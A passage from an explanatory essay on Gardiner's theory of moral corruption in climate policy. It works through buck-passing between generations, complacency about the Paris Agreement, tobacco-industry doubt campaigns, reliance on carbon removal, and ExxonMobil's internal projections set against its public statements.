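A version of the earlier factory example shows how the two can differ. Suppose two neighbouring countries each have two factories, the first earning its country 3 and the second earning 1. Each factory harms the neighbouring country by 2 during the lifetimes of people alive now, and by another 3 after they have died. Since all the harm falls on the neighbour, each country will run both factories if there is no treaty. The table shows the results for each country.

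| Factories running in each country | Earnings | Harm to the living | Net result for the living | Harm to later people | Net result for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| One | 3 | 2 | +1 | 3 | −2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Governments that represented everyone, including later people, would agree to close all the factories, because 0 is the best result in the last column. If they represented only the living, they would agree to close one factory each, which gives their citizens +1. That treaty would solve a real prisoner's dilemma, and the governments could accurately boast that it had halved the harm to later people, who would still lose 3 in each country.

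These governments already have the treaty that suits them best. An economist who assumed that they represented future citizens would probably miss this, and might blame the remaining harm on weak enforcement or difficult negotiations and recommend more talks. Gardiner argues that a generation's success with its own commons problem is no evidence that it wants to solve the intergenerational one.

### Can theorists be corrupted too?

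Gardiner then raises "a very unpleasant thought", that the theoretical debate may be corrupt as well as the political one. The bargaining model may be popular partly because it suits the current generation. It directs attention to international politics and scientific uncertainty, which make action look difficult, and away from duties to future people, which require action.

He puts this forward as a possibility and identifies who would benefit if scholars overlooked the conflict between generations. To show that this benefit made the model popular, he would need evidence, for example, that governments favoured researchers who used it or that economists defended the assumption because they liked its results. The 2006 paper offers no such evidence.

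Researchers also have ordinary reasons to model climate change as a tragedy of the commons. Garrett Hardin had made the idea famous in 1968, so it was already familiar when climate change became a political issue. States sign treaties, so they are natural units of analysis. The model is also an odd choice for anyone who wants an excuse for inaction, since it implies that every country would gain from joint action.

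Gardiner's suspicion could be partly right even if the scholars are sincere. An economist might adopt the assumption for convenience, and politicians might then prefer his work because following it would require less of them. The corruption would then lie in how politicians chose their advice. But this too would need evidence, for example that they ignored equally good studies with less welcome conclusions.

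Matthias Fritsch, who commented on *We Never Had Paris*, asked why capitalism isn't more central to Gardiner's analysis. In his reply, Gardiner imagines less sympathetic critics who say that the perfect moral storm hides the destructive power of capitalism and so encourages moral corruption itself. He answers that focusing on capitalism alone would also distort the picture, because many powerful fossil fuel companies belong to states and the Soviet economies had a poor environmental record without relying on markets.

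This is a reasonable defence, but an economist could say much the same about the bargaining model. Every account of a complicated problem leaves something out, and someone usually benefits from the omission, so a convenient omission isn't enough to show that an account is corrupt.

In the 2021 interview with Conrad and colleagues, Gardiner points to a double standard as a better sign of corruption. He accepts that philosophers should ask sceptical questions about the value of future people and of nature, but he worries that they apply different standards to living humans. The value of living humans also raises plenty of philosophical puzzles, yet few people treat these as a reason to doubt that living humans matter. He suspects that people are "primed to favour framings that make the whole thing less demanding on us". A double standard is easier to check than a hidden motive, because critics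 can compare how the same person treats two similar questions. They would still have to rule out real differences between the questions, such as the non-identity problem, which arises for future people but not for those already alive.

### Complacency

Complacent people look at the problem but stop once they see that someone is acting, without checking whether the action is enough. They often do this after a visible effort, such as a new agreement, target or budget. Complacency is comfortable because it lets people feel relieved and take credit long before anyone can measure the results.

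Confidence is not complacency when people have good grounds for it. If the town rebuilds its sea wall to a tested standard and inspects it every year, the residents can reasonably stop worrying. A storm worse than any on record might still break the wall, but that would not show that they had been complacent. The council would be complacent if it repaired a tenth of the wall and announced that the problem was under control, whether or not a storm ever came.

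In the interview with Conrad and colleagues, Gardiner described people who "act as if we can't be corrupt because we're doing something". He had just watched the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow. The world needed to halve its emissions within the decade, he said, but he would not be surprised if they fell only slightly or even rose. He thought it would be "highly complacent" to believe that governments were making the kind of progress needed, and that doing better than nothing was the wrong standard.

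Gardiner's dispute with the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) is about which standard is right. UNEP's yearly report compares the world's expected emissions with the cuts needed to meet the goals of the Paris Agreement. In the 2025 report, as Gardiner quotes it, UNEP argued that it would be wrong to treat inadequate climate action as a failure of the agreement, and called the agreement's role in driving action "indisputable". It cited lower projections, more pledges to reach net zero emissions, better governance and the rapid spread of renewable energy.

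When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, their policies pointed to warming of just below 4°C this century, according to UNEP figures in IISD's *New NDCs Narrow Emissions Gap but Gap Remains Large*. By 2025 the figure was 2.8°C. The projection that assumes countries also keep their pledges had fallen from between 3 and 3.5°C to between 2.3 and 2.5°C. UNEP conceded that changes in its methods make the figures hard to compare, but it still concluded that projected warming had fallen significantly. In its web article *The world is likely to exceed a key global warming target soon* (2025), UNEP credited the fall of about one degree in the pledge-based projection to commitments that the agreement had inspired.

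In its *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025), UNEP was much less positive about recent progress. The 2.8°C figure was 0.3°C lower than a year earlier, but changes in method accounted for a third of that drop, and US withdrawal from the agreement would cancel about another 0.1°C. If countries kept all their pledges, emissions in 2035 would be 12 to 15 per cent below their 2019 level, whereas limiting warming to 2°C would take a cut of 35 per cent, and limiting it to 1.5°C would take 55 per cent.

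Gardiner replies that UNEP's defence counts any improvement as a success. He thinks we should normally judge an effort by its aim, and the aim was to prevent dangerous climate change. He imagines a sports coach who declares at the start of the season that his team is unstoppable. With a few games left, the team can no longer reach the play-offs, but the coach claims credit for beating a couple of weak opponents. Gardiner calls the refusal to admit failure at this point "dangerously complacent".

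The comparison works well against politicians who called the agreement a triumph in 2015, but less well as a measure of what the agreement achieved. A team either reaches the play-offs or it doesn't, whereas climate damage increases with every fraction of a degree. If the agreement helped bring projected warming down from nearly 4°C to 2.8°C, it has spared many people serious harm, even though it has missed its target.

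Gardiner also thinks the projections are too optimistic. UNEP's main figures are levels that warming has a 66 per cent chance of staying below, which leaves about a one-in-three chance that it will exceed them. He praises UNEP for adding figures for a 90 per cent chance, which make the more dangerous outcomes easier to see. But the graphs still show current policies as the worst case, although governments could abandon those policies and burn more fossil fuel.

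Even if projected warming has fallen, the Paris Agreement may not be the cause. Gardiner argues that countries have often pledged what they already planned to do for other reasons. He notes that UNEP called 2009 to 2019 a "lost decade" because emissions in 2019 were roughly what its 2009 business-as-usual scenario had projected. That is good evidence that earlier pledges achieved little, but it covers only the first few years of the Paris Agreement.

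He also cites a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues, which attributed part of the fall in carbon intensity (carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output) to the agreement but found that economic growth had offset the gain. This supports his view that the overall results are poor, but it also suggests that the agreement made some difference. Researchers could say how much only by estimating what governments and energy companies would have done without it. UNEP's word "indisputable" is therefore too strong, but the possibility of other causes doesn't show that the agreement had no effect.

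Gardiner denies that falling projections are evidence against the perfect moral storm. His theory predicts that older generations, and especially their elites, will do enough to protect themselves and to appear to be making progress, not that they will do nothing. The treaty in the factory example fits this prediction, because it improves the result for everyone from −6 to −2 and is also what a selfish generation would choose.

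The reply is consistent, but it makes the theory harder to test, since both failure and partial success now fit it. Better evidence would come from policies that place a heavy burden on today's decision-makers and mostly benefit people after those decision-makers have died. If governments adopted many such policies, Gardiner would have to explain why. Cheap solar power is weaker evidence, because the living gain from it too.

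UNEP's next report, published in October 2026, contains evidence for each side. The agency accepted that warming will now exceed 1.5°C, at least temporarily. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 but have grown by only 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. The report's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), adds that solar and wind power have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts and that there is evidence that climate policies are reducing emissions. But it also reports that emissions rose in 124 countries over the past decade and fell in 63, and that the increases were four times as large as the reductions. Projected warming under current policies is still 2.8°C. Under pledges it is now 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

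UNEP itself does not seem complacent. It titled its 2025 report *Off Target* and called for far larger cuts than governments had promised. A minister would be complacent if she quoted the one-degree fall, left out the cuts still needed, and decided that her own country could wait.

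## How do unreasonable doubt, unwarranted deference and delusion distort belief?

A councillor can read all of an engineer's report recommending repairs to a sea wall, still believe what suits him, and vote against the repairs with a clear conscience. He may insist that nobody has proved the wall will fail, which is unreasonable doubt if he asks for more proof than the decision needs. He may take the word of the firm that built the wall, which is unwarranted deference if he has no good reason to think the firm competent and impartial. Or he may understand the report but sincerely believe that the wall will hold because it always has, which is delusion.

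### How much proof does a precaution need?

Doubt is a normal part of science, and new risks are nearly always uncertain. How sure people need to be before they act depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose the repairs cost 1 and would prevent harm of 100 if the engineer is right that the wall is failing. If *p* is the probability that she is right, leaving the wall alone has an expected cost of 100*p*, so repairing it is cheaper when *p* is above 1 per cent.

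The threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the harm it would prevent. It rises to 2 per cent if the repairs have only an even chance of working, and to 20 per cent if they work but cost 20. A councillor who wants to be 95 per cent sure before spending 1 is acting as if the harm were only about 1.05. He may never have disputed the estimate of 100 for the harm, but his demand makes sense only if he rejects that estimate or has some other reason for delay.

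The best such reason is that better evidence may arrive soon. Suppose a free survey would settle the question within a year. If the wall is certain to last that long, the council should wait, because it will then pay for repairs only if the wall needs them. But suppose that, if the wall is failing, a year's delay lets in flooding that causes 10 units of the harm, so that later repairs can prevent only the other 90. Waiting then has an expected loss of 11*p* (10 for the flooding and 1 for the repairs), against a certain loss of 1 for acting at once. Waiting is better only if *p* is below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. The survey raises the threshold a good deal, but it is still far below certainty. The argument for waiting also fails if the council never orders the survey.

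A high threshold can also hide intergenerational buck-passing. If people alive now would suffer only 2 of the 100, and cared only about their own losses, they would do best to act only once the probability passed 50 per cent. They could say they were waiting until the danger was more likely than not, which would sound like scientific caution. But they would have reached that threshold by ignoring the 98 that falls on their successors.

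Some demands for near-certainty are reasonable. Criminal courts set a high standard of proof because convicting an innocent person seems much worse than acquitting a guilty one. A precaution may carry grave risks of its own, in which case its true cost is more than 1. The calculation also becomes unreliable when the alleged harm is enormous and its probability tiny, since nobody can tell a chance of one in a million from one in a billion. Anyone who demands near-certainty before acting on a long-term risk has to show that reasons like these apply.

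Doubt can also be unreasonable because no evidence would change it. Gardiner gives doubts about basic climate science that are "impervious to evidence" as the most obvious example of moral corruption. One way to detect such doubt is to ask the doubter what would change his mind, then see whether he changes it when that evidence arrives.

People can also wrongly treat uncertainty about one question as a reason for doubt about another. In a note to his 2006 paper, Gardiner cites Rado Dimitrov's argument that uncertainty about the effects on individual countries is what really obstructs international agreements. A government can be honestly unsure how much rain its country will get in 2080 and still have no reason to doubt that emissions warm the planet.

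### The tobacco industry

The best-known campaign to create unreasonable doubt was about cigarettes. By late 1953, hospital studies in Britain and the United States had found that heavy smoking was much more common among lung cancer patients than among other patients, and American researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting them with tobacco tar. That December, the heads of leading American cigarette companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The next month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, telling readers that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promising to pay for research.

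The tobacco companies only had to keep open the question of whether cigarettes were safe, not prove that they were. Paying for research helped, because they could always ask people to wait for the next result. An executive at one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product", which he considered the best way to compete with the facts the public already knew.

Those who demanded proof confused what scientists had established with what a smoker had reason to do. Suppose a smoker in 1954 valued a lifetime of cigarettes as much as one extra year of life. Researchers later found that lifelong smokers die about ten years early on average. If he had known smoking might take that many years, he should have stopped once he thought the chance was above 10 per cent. Nobody knew the ten-year figure in 1954, but even if he had feared losing only two years, he should have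 stopped once he thought the danger more likely than not.

Some early doubts that smoking causes lung cancer deserved an answer. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, argued in the late 1950s that the same genes might make people more likely to smoke and to develop cancer. He smoked a pipe and took consulting fees from the tobacco industry, but other researchers could still examine his idea on its merits. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that if smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, a hidden cause would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers to explain the whole difference. Nobody had found such a cause. Fisher's explanation was reasonable to raise in 1957, but unreasonable to repeat decades later without answering Cornfield's argument.

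In 1964, a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Tobacco companies publicly disputed the link for decades afterwards, and Philip Morris acknowledged the medical consensus on its website only in 1999. Some of the industry's own scientists had accepted the link much earlier, so the campaign was also a case of false witness.

The campaign worked partly because many smokers wanted to believe it. A smoker who mainly risked his own health was deceiving himself, but a legislator who used the same doubts to delay health warnings came closer to moral corruption, because he had a duty to protect other people.

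### Trusting the wrong authority

Unwarranted deference is not in Gardiner's 2006 list, his 2026 list, or the list in Bryan Walker's CleanTechies review of the 2011 book. It is therefore an addition to Gardiner's account, but it fits his definition, because people can weaken a moral claim by choosing whom to believe about it. They can accept a convenient authority as uncritically as Gardiner thinks they accept a convenient argument.

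People can't avoid deferring to others. Hardly any voter can check a climate model, and a councillor who ignored all engineers would make worse decisions than one who trusted most of them. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree, and suggested looking at their qualifications, interests and past record, among other things.

The council can apply these tests to its advisers. An adviser should be competent in the specific question, since a firm that builds good walls may know little about how they decay in salt water. She should also be independent, with nothing to gain from a particular answer. The firm that built the wall fails this test because it may have to pay if the wall is defective. Finally, she should have a record that others can check. In Goldman's example, people who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see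 whether the eclipse she predicted occurs.

Advisers should also be independent of one another. Suppose the council thinks the wall is equally likely to be sound or failing, and each engineer it consults is right 80 per cent of the time. If two engineers inspect the wall separately and both call it sound, the probability that it is sound is 94 per cent. If the second copies the first, the probability is only 80 per cent.

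Long-term risks make an adviser's record harder to check, because people who rely on a forecast for 2100 today probably won't live to see whether it comes true. The best substitute is a record of shorter-term forecasts, such as how well older climate models predicted the warming that has happened since.

The cigarette companies understood how useful a respected authority could be, so they set up a research committee and appointed Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who had run the country's main cancer society, as its scientific director. Little was well qualified, but the companies funded the committee. A smoker who dismissed the hospital studies and accepted the committee's reassurances was guilty of both unreasonable doubt, which is trusting good authorities too little, and unwarranted deference, which is trusting poor ones too much. Holding both sources to the same tests would have corrected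 both mistakes, whereas resolving to be more sceptical in general, or more trusting, would have corrected only one.

Even a good expert may have no special authority on the moral part of a question. Philosophers disagree about whether people should accept moral claims purely on someone else's word. Knutzen writes in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency* that the best-known objection is that this limits people's understanding, and that some defenders reply that it can improve their decisions.

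Technical climate advice often contains a moral judgement that is easy to miss. Analysts commonly count a plan as meeting a temperature limit if it gives a 50 or 66 per cent chance of staying below that limit. Gardiner points out that how much protection to give future people is an ethical question, yet the Paris process requires neither the modellers nor the governments to answer it. He calls a 50 per cent chance "shamefully irresponsible". A minister who adopts the usual figure in the name of following the science leaves a moral choice to analysts whose expertise is not in ethics.

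Deference to institutions has limits too. In his 2017 paper, Gardiner argues that individuals can delegate their responsibilities to collective institutions, but that if an institution fails, the responsibilities return to them and they must repair it or find another way. Citizens who leave climate change to the United Nations therefore need to know whether its efforts are working, and they can't rely on its own assessment alone. In 2023, as Gardiner recounts, the first official review of progress under the Paris Agreement credited the agreement with driving "near-universal climate action". The UN climate body was judging its own work, and the review was limited to collective progress, so it could not hold any country to account. Its praise could still be accurate, but people should check it against independent projections.

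### Delusion, lying and optimism

A deluded person in this sense must sincerely believe what he says, but he need not be mentally ill. Moore (2016), in *Always the hero to ourselves*, gives the example of Ken Lay, the former chief executive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Lay claimed in a 2004 television interview that his integrity mattered most to him. Moore thinks he probably felt completely sincere. A jury convicted him of fraud two years later. He may have lied to investors about the company's finances and still been deluded about his own character.

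Outsiders often can't tell delusion from lying. Gardiner quotes the economist Clive Spash, who wrote in 2016 that the gap between governments' economic policies and the Paris targets could only reflect "total cynicism or total delusion". Spash left out less dramatic explanations. A government may have hoped to close the gap later, or its climate and finance ministries may never have compared their plans.

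Philosophers also dispute whether people deceive themselves intentionally, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* lists among the central puzzles about self-deception. People can be to blame for deceiving themselves even if they never intended to. For example, a comforting belief may occur to someone, who then keeps it without checking because he would rather not find out that it is false.

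Optimists are not deluded if they have good grounds for expecting things to go well. People can also hope for something they think unlikely. A patient with a one-in-twenty chance of recovery can hope to recover and still make a will. He would be deluded if he understood the odds but came to believe he would almost certainly recover.

Gardiner makes a similar point about people who defend the Paris Agreement because the world could conceivably still meet its goals. Many things are possible, he replies, but relying on luck is often wrong. In his reply to critics, he also describes confidence in national pledges to reach net zero emissions decades from now as "a triumph of hope over experience".

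### Carbon removal

Climate targets now depend on high hopes for carbon removal, which means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it, for example in new forests or underground. The UN expects warming to pass 1.5°C and has outlined how temperatures might come down again, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says world must navigate 'reality' of 1.5C overshoot* (2026). Reaching net zero by mid-century is no longer enough to secure the 1.5°C target. The world will have to remove more carbon dioxide than it emits, as Schumer explains in *What Are Net-Negative Emissions?* (2026).

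*The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures. Baxter and Wilson (2026) set out the gap between what governments have pledged and what their scenarios require.

| Carbon removal | Billion tonnes of CO₂ a year |
|---|---|
| Current total | 2.2 |
| Newer methods alone | 0.001 |
| Pledged for 2050 | 3.6 |
| Needed by 2050 to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 8.8 |

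Carbon dioxide removal currently equals about 5 per cent of the world's yearly carbon dioxide emissions, according to Terra Daily's *Carbon dioxide removal slow to take off, alarming scientists*. Most of it comes from planting and restoring forests. Newer methods, such as machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air, provide only 0.05 per cent.

Total removal would have to grow fourfold by 2050, or about 6 per cent a year. Much of the increase may have to come from the newer methods, because forests compete with farms for land. If the older methods doubled their contribution to 4.4 billion tonnes, the newer ones would have to grow about 4,000-fold, or 41 per cent a year for 24 years.

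Science Media Centre Spain's *Carbon removal will need to grow faster than solar power* compares the growth carbon removal needs with that of the fastest clean-energy transitions. The world's solar capacity has grown more than a thousandfold since 2000, so very fast growth is possible. But people buy solar panels for the electricity, and few have a similar reason to buy carbon removal, so governments would probably have to pay for much of it or require companies to do so.

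Massimo Tavoni, a climate economist, told the news agency AFP in June 2026 that interest was "much less than just two or three years ago". But Schumer (2026), in *As the US Carbon Dioxide Removal Market Retreats, Other Governments Step Up*, describes more activity outside the US.

Gardiner cites a 2016 paper, published soon after the Paris Agreement, in which Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters found that very few scenarios for limiting warming even to 2°C did not include carbon dioxide removal. The scenarios relied mainly on growing plants, burning them for energy and storing the carbon dioxide, a technology that Anderson and Peters considered highly speculative. They called relying on it "an unjust and high-stakes gamble", because poor communities with low emissions would suffer most if it failed. Gardiner argues that much of the mainstream discussion conveniently obscures the gamble, and he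 sees this as moral corruption. In his reply to critics, he adds that UNEP doubts whether removal on a massive scale is viable, but that its main graphs do not seem to reflect that doubt.

A version of the threshold calculation shows how reliable a rescue would have to be. Suppose a country can cut its emissions now at a cost of 10, or leave its successors to remove the carbon later. Removal will cost them 4 if it works, and they will suffer harm of 100 if it fails. If *q* is the probability that it works, relying on removal has an expected cost of 4*q* + 100(1 − *q*), which is below 10 only when *q* is above about 94 per cent. Someone who demands near-certainty that a danger is real but accepts a speculative rescue has the two standards backwards. People alive now pay 10 if they cut emissions and nothing if they don't, so they have an incentive to believe in the rescue however unlikely it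 is.

Scientists are not deluded merely because they include large-scale carbon removal in a scenario. They claim only that temperatures would fall if removal grew as the scenario assumes, and Edwards and colleagues publish the shortfall. Some reliance on removal is also now unavoidable. Carbon Brief's *The current state of carbon dioxide removal around the world* reports that once warming passes 1.5°C, only large-scale removal can bring it back to the target. The 1.5°C scenarios also require steep and immediate cuts in emissions.

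The assumption becomes a delusion when people treat it as a forecast and keep believing it even as the evidence for it weakens. A government that recognised the gamble would pay for removal, set deadlines for expanding it, and plan deeper emissions cuts in case it fell short. Governments have pledged less than half of the removal needed to return to 1.5°C, so a minister who says he is confident of that return is relying on removal that nobody has promised. He is lying if he privately expects the removal to fail, complacent if he has never asked about the figures, and deluded if he knows them and sincerely expects the removal to happen anyway.

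## How do pandering, false witness and hypocrisy mislead others?

People can be distracted or deluded on their own, but pandering, false witness and hypocrisy all involve misleading other people. A mayor who doesn't want to pay for a new sea wall could do all three. He panders if he builds a cheap promenade because he knows the residents would like one, and calls it flood protection. He bears false witness if he tells them the engineer found the old wall sound when she reported that it was failing. He is a hypocrite if he says he always puts the town's grandchildren first while he spends the repair fund on his own offices.

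The mayor misleads the residents about what would keep the water out when he panders, about the state of the wall when he misreports the survey, and about himself when he boasts of his concern. Gardiner does not draw these distinctions himself.

### Pandering and shadow solutions

Someone who panders tells or gives people what they want instead of what the problem requires. Elected leaders are supposed to care what voters want, and a popular policy may also be the right one. But a leader panders when he chooses a policy to please voters without asking whether it would work. He has to know what they want, but he doesn't have to know that the policy is inadequate, because he may never have checked.

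People often welcome being misled. In *Sense and Sensibility*, John Dashwood liked hearing from his wife that he was generous, and voters may be glad to hear that a small effort is enough. When the problem is long-term, the people with the most to lose are future generations, who are not there to hear these claims.

Gardiner is most interested in pandering through shadow solutions, which serve those with power now but pass for solutions to the whole problem. He explains them by describing three versions of the global climate problem, which differ in whose interests national leaders promote:

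- **Stewardship.** Leaders protect all their country's citizens, including those born in the distant future.
- **Generational bias.** Leaders promote only the interests of current citizens, or perhaps just the older and more powerful ones.
- **Elite bias.** Political and economic leaders promote only their own interests, over the next few elections or business cycles.

Each version needs international cooperation, but an agreement that solves one may do little for another. Suppose two neighbouring countries can each cut their emissions in up to four steps. Each country's emissions harm only its neighbour, so neither gains by making cuts alone, and even the first step needs a treaty. The table shows what each step costs a country and how much harm the country avoids when its neighbour takes the same step.

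| Step | Cost | Harm avoided for leaders in the next few years | Harm avoided for everyone alive now | Harm avoided for everyone, including later people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 10 |
| Second | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 10 |
| Third | 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 10 |
| Fourth | 8 | 1.5 | 3 | 10 |

Assume for simplicity that leaders always count the full cost. Leaders who served only themselves would stop after the first step, because the second step costs 2 and spares them only 1.5 in harm. Leaders who served everyone alive now would stop after the second. Good stewards would take all four, because even the last step prevents harm of 10 at a cost of 8.

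A two-step treaty would be a real achievement. It would prevent harm of 20 in each country at a cost of 3, and the leaders could truthfully say that they had halved the damage. If they announced instead that they had protected future generations, the treaty would become a shadow solution, because they would have left another 20 of harm that they could have prevented for 12. A one-step treaty that suited only the leaders would leave 30.

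Gardiner expected in 2011 that shadow solutions would grow stronger as the danger came closer. In the example, if people alive now came to expect harm of 5 from each missing step instead of 3, they would find the third step worth its cost of 4. The treaty would improve even though they cared no more about later generations than before.

Gardiner also expects the mix of policies to show whose interests leaders are serving. Older people would gain more from 40-year flood defence plans, military spending or solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet quickly) than from emissions cuts whose benefits arrive over centuries. A government that spent heavily on the first three and little on emissions cuts would fit his description. But it might have other reasons for doing so, since poor countries already need flood defences.

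### Was the Paris Agreement a shadow solution?

Leaders praised the Paris Agreement extravagantly when they adopted it in December 2015. The French president, François Hollande, told delegates they could stand proudly before their children and grandchildren. Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, called it "a monumental success for the planet and its people". Gardiner notes that the European Union's environment commissioner had used very similar words in 2001 about the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty. Seven years later, the head of the UN climate secretariat said Kyoto had not worked as a way of reducing emissions.

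Gardiner argues that the praise for the 2015 Paris Agreement bore little relation to what governments had agreed. Each country sets its own pledge, with no common rule for working out a fair share and no penalty for missing the pledge. Negotiators weakened the text by replacing "commitments" with "contributions". Very late in the talks, after the United States objected, "shall" became "should" in a passage on what rich countries would do. The French hosts called the original word a typographical error. John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, reportedly described the 1.5°C target as more of an aspiration than a must-do. Analysts expected warming of between 2.6 and 3.6°C under the first pledges.

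Gardiner quotes Robert Keohane and Michael Oppenheimer, who argued in 2016 that governments gained more in reputation by joining the Paris Agreement than it cost them. Keeping and strengthening their pledges would be expensive, but those costs would come later. Such a deal would suit leaders who look only a few years ahead.

Defenders reply that a weak agreement covering nearly every country was the best one available. Anne-Marie Slaughter, an international relations scholar and former US diplomat, granted that it "falls woefully short" by the standards of a traditional treaty, but called it the only approach that could work. This view had some basis, because binding emissions targets would probably have needed the consent of the US Senate, which was very unlikely to give it, and the United States had already abandoned Kyoto.

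In their reply to Gardiner, David Schmidtz and Dan Shahar (2026) add that it is normal and predictable for global diplomacy to fail at a problem this hard. If they are right, the ordinary difficulties of negotiation could explain why the agreement is weak, without any moral corruption.

Gardiner answers that after thirty years of talks, nobody can keep defending each weak agreement as a first step. He sees no reason why first steps must be weak, and thinks people should try to change the limits of current institutions instead of accepting them. The concessions to the United States also failed to keep it in the agreement, which it has now left twice.

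The defence explains why a sincere government might have signed. In the example, a negotiator who could get agreement on only one step would be right to take it. But the defence does not justify telling the public that the step was a monumental success. Slaughter did not pander, because she told her readers how weak the agreement was. Barack Obama fell somewhere in between, saying that the agreement, like any other, was imperfect, but also that it established the enduring framework the world needed.

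Leaders may also have exaggerated to persuade other governments and investors that change was coming. Gardiner sees some merit in the idea that the agreement could be a useful rallying point, a "positive illusion", but thinks its flaws outweigh this. The dispute over how much the agreement has achieved includes whether the optimism helped.

The evidence that leaders oversold the agreement is therefore stronger than the evidence that they designed it to serve only the powerful. The 1.5°C goal was a central demand of some of the poorest and most vulnerable countries. Leaders who cared only about themselves might still have conceded it, since a non-binding goal demands little of them.

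### False witness: what ExxonMobil knew and said

A false witness misreports the facts, or what has been done, to people who rely on the report. The clearest case is a lie, in which the speaker knows the truth and says something else. Someone who vouches for a claim without checking it can also be a false witness if others depend on her to check it. Someone who takes reasonable care but still gets the facts wrong has only made a mistake.

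Gardiner sees a risk of false witness in extravagant praise for weak agreements, but praise is partly opinion, so it is hard to prove false. The oil company ExxonMobil is a better test case, because researchers can compare what its scientists told its managers with what the company told the public.

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), collected 32 internal documents written between 1977 and 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists. Twelve of these documents contained a total of 16 temperature projections. Exxon or ExxonMobil scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from other researchers.

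The study compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019. It counted a projection as accurate if statistical uncertainty could explain the difference between the projected and observed trends. On a simple comparison of warming per decade, 10 of the 16 projections (63 per cent) were accurate, two projected too much warming and four projected too little.

A good climate model can give a wrong temperature if its users misjudge how much carbon dioxide people will emit. The study therefore ran a second test, which compared warming with the change in the heating effect of greenhouse gases, and 12 of the 16 projections passed. Several projections were high, low or middle versions of one forecast. When the researchers counted each graph or table only once, 10 of 12 passed the simple test, which gives the 83 per cent at the top of their published range.

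On average, the company's scientists projected warming of 0.20°C per decade, with an uncertainty of 0.04°C. Eighteen projections by academic and government scientists averaged 0.19°C. The study also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100 per cent means perfect agreement with observations and zero means no better than a forecast of no warming. The company's projections averaged 67 per cent, and those from its own models scored 72 to 75 per cent. The independent projections averaged 69 per cent.

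The company's public statements were very different. A 1988 internal memo had recommended emphasising the uncertainty in the science. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or more often, sheer speculation". In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said the models were not good enough to show how the effects of carbon dioxide at 600 parts per million would differ from those at 450. Exxon's own 1982 projection had put the difference at 1.3°C.

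Supran and colleagues have better evidence of what the company knew than the later success of its forecasts, since nobody in 1982 could have been sure how accurate the models were. The company's projections agreed with independent ones, and its scientists reported a similar degree of uncertainty and ruled out the possibility of no human-caused warming. They also expected this warming to become detectable by 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change announced in 1995 that scientists had detected it, four years before Raymond's remark.

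ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone. In *Exxon scientists knew almost exactly how bad climate change would be*, Borenstein and Bussewitz (2023) quote its spokesman Todd Spitler, who said the company's understanding had developed along with that of the wider scientific community. He said critics had recast "well intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign, and pointed to more than 150 papers by the company's scientists. According to Michigan Public (2023), ExxonMobil sent this reply before the study came out and had not addressed its specific findings. ExxonMobil called an earlier study, published in 2017 by two of the same researchers, inaccurate and the work of activists, and maintained that its statements had been consistent with its understanding of the science.

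Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and have supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in such companies. Readers therefore have reason to examine the researchers' choices carefully, but they can check the projections against public documents.

Spitler's reply defends the company's scientists, whose work Supran and colleagues praise, but it does not help Raymond. If the company's understanding kept pace with that of other scientists, the company had much less doubt in 1999 than he expressed. The published papers show that the company didn't hide its research from everyone, but few people read climate journals, and many more would have heard what the chief executive said.

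Oreskes distinguishes the "hype and spin" of ordinary advertising from an outright lie, and accuses ExxonMobil of lying. The study supports the slightly weaker conclusion that the company's leaders contradicted its scientists. It doesn't show which documents Raymond or Tillerson had read. A company can mislead people even if none of its employees lies, because those who speak for it in public may not know what its scientists know. Executives who deny a danger without asking their own experts are still false witnesses, since the public relies on them to have asked.

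Massachusetts's lawsuit against ExxonMobil has produced evidence of what people at the company knew in a more recent case. Kusnetz (2026), in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil*, reported that the state's filings include internal documents that the public had not seen before. The climate advocate Regunberg (2026), in *New documents show just how much Exxon knew*, quotes testimony from Joseph Weissman, a scientist on the company's former programme to make fuel from algae. Asked about a press release that promoted the fuel as a climate solution, Weissman called its claims "patently false" and added, "And I told them so."

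If his account is accurate, the people responsible for the press release could not claim they didn't know. But it is the testimony of one witness, selected by a critic of the company. Courts have not always sided with such critics. *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* notes that ExxonMobil won a case in New York in 2019. That case was about what the company had told investors, not whether it had misled the public about climate science.

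### Hypocrisy

Regunberg also quotes an internal memo about the algae programme, which gave one aim as making consumers believe that ExxonMobil "is committed to helping solve climate change". The company wanted people to believe something about its own character, and this distinguishes hypocrisy from other false reports.

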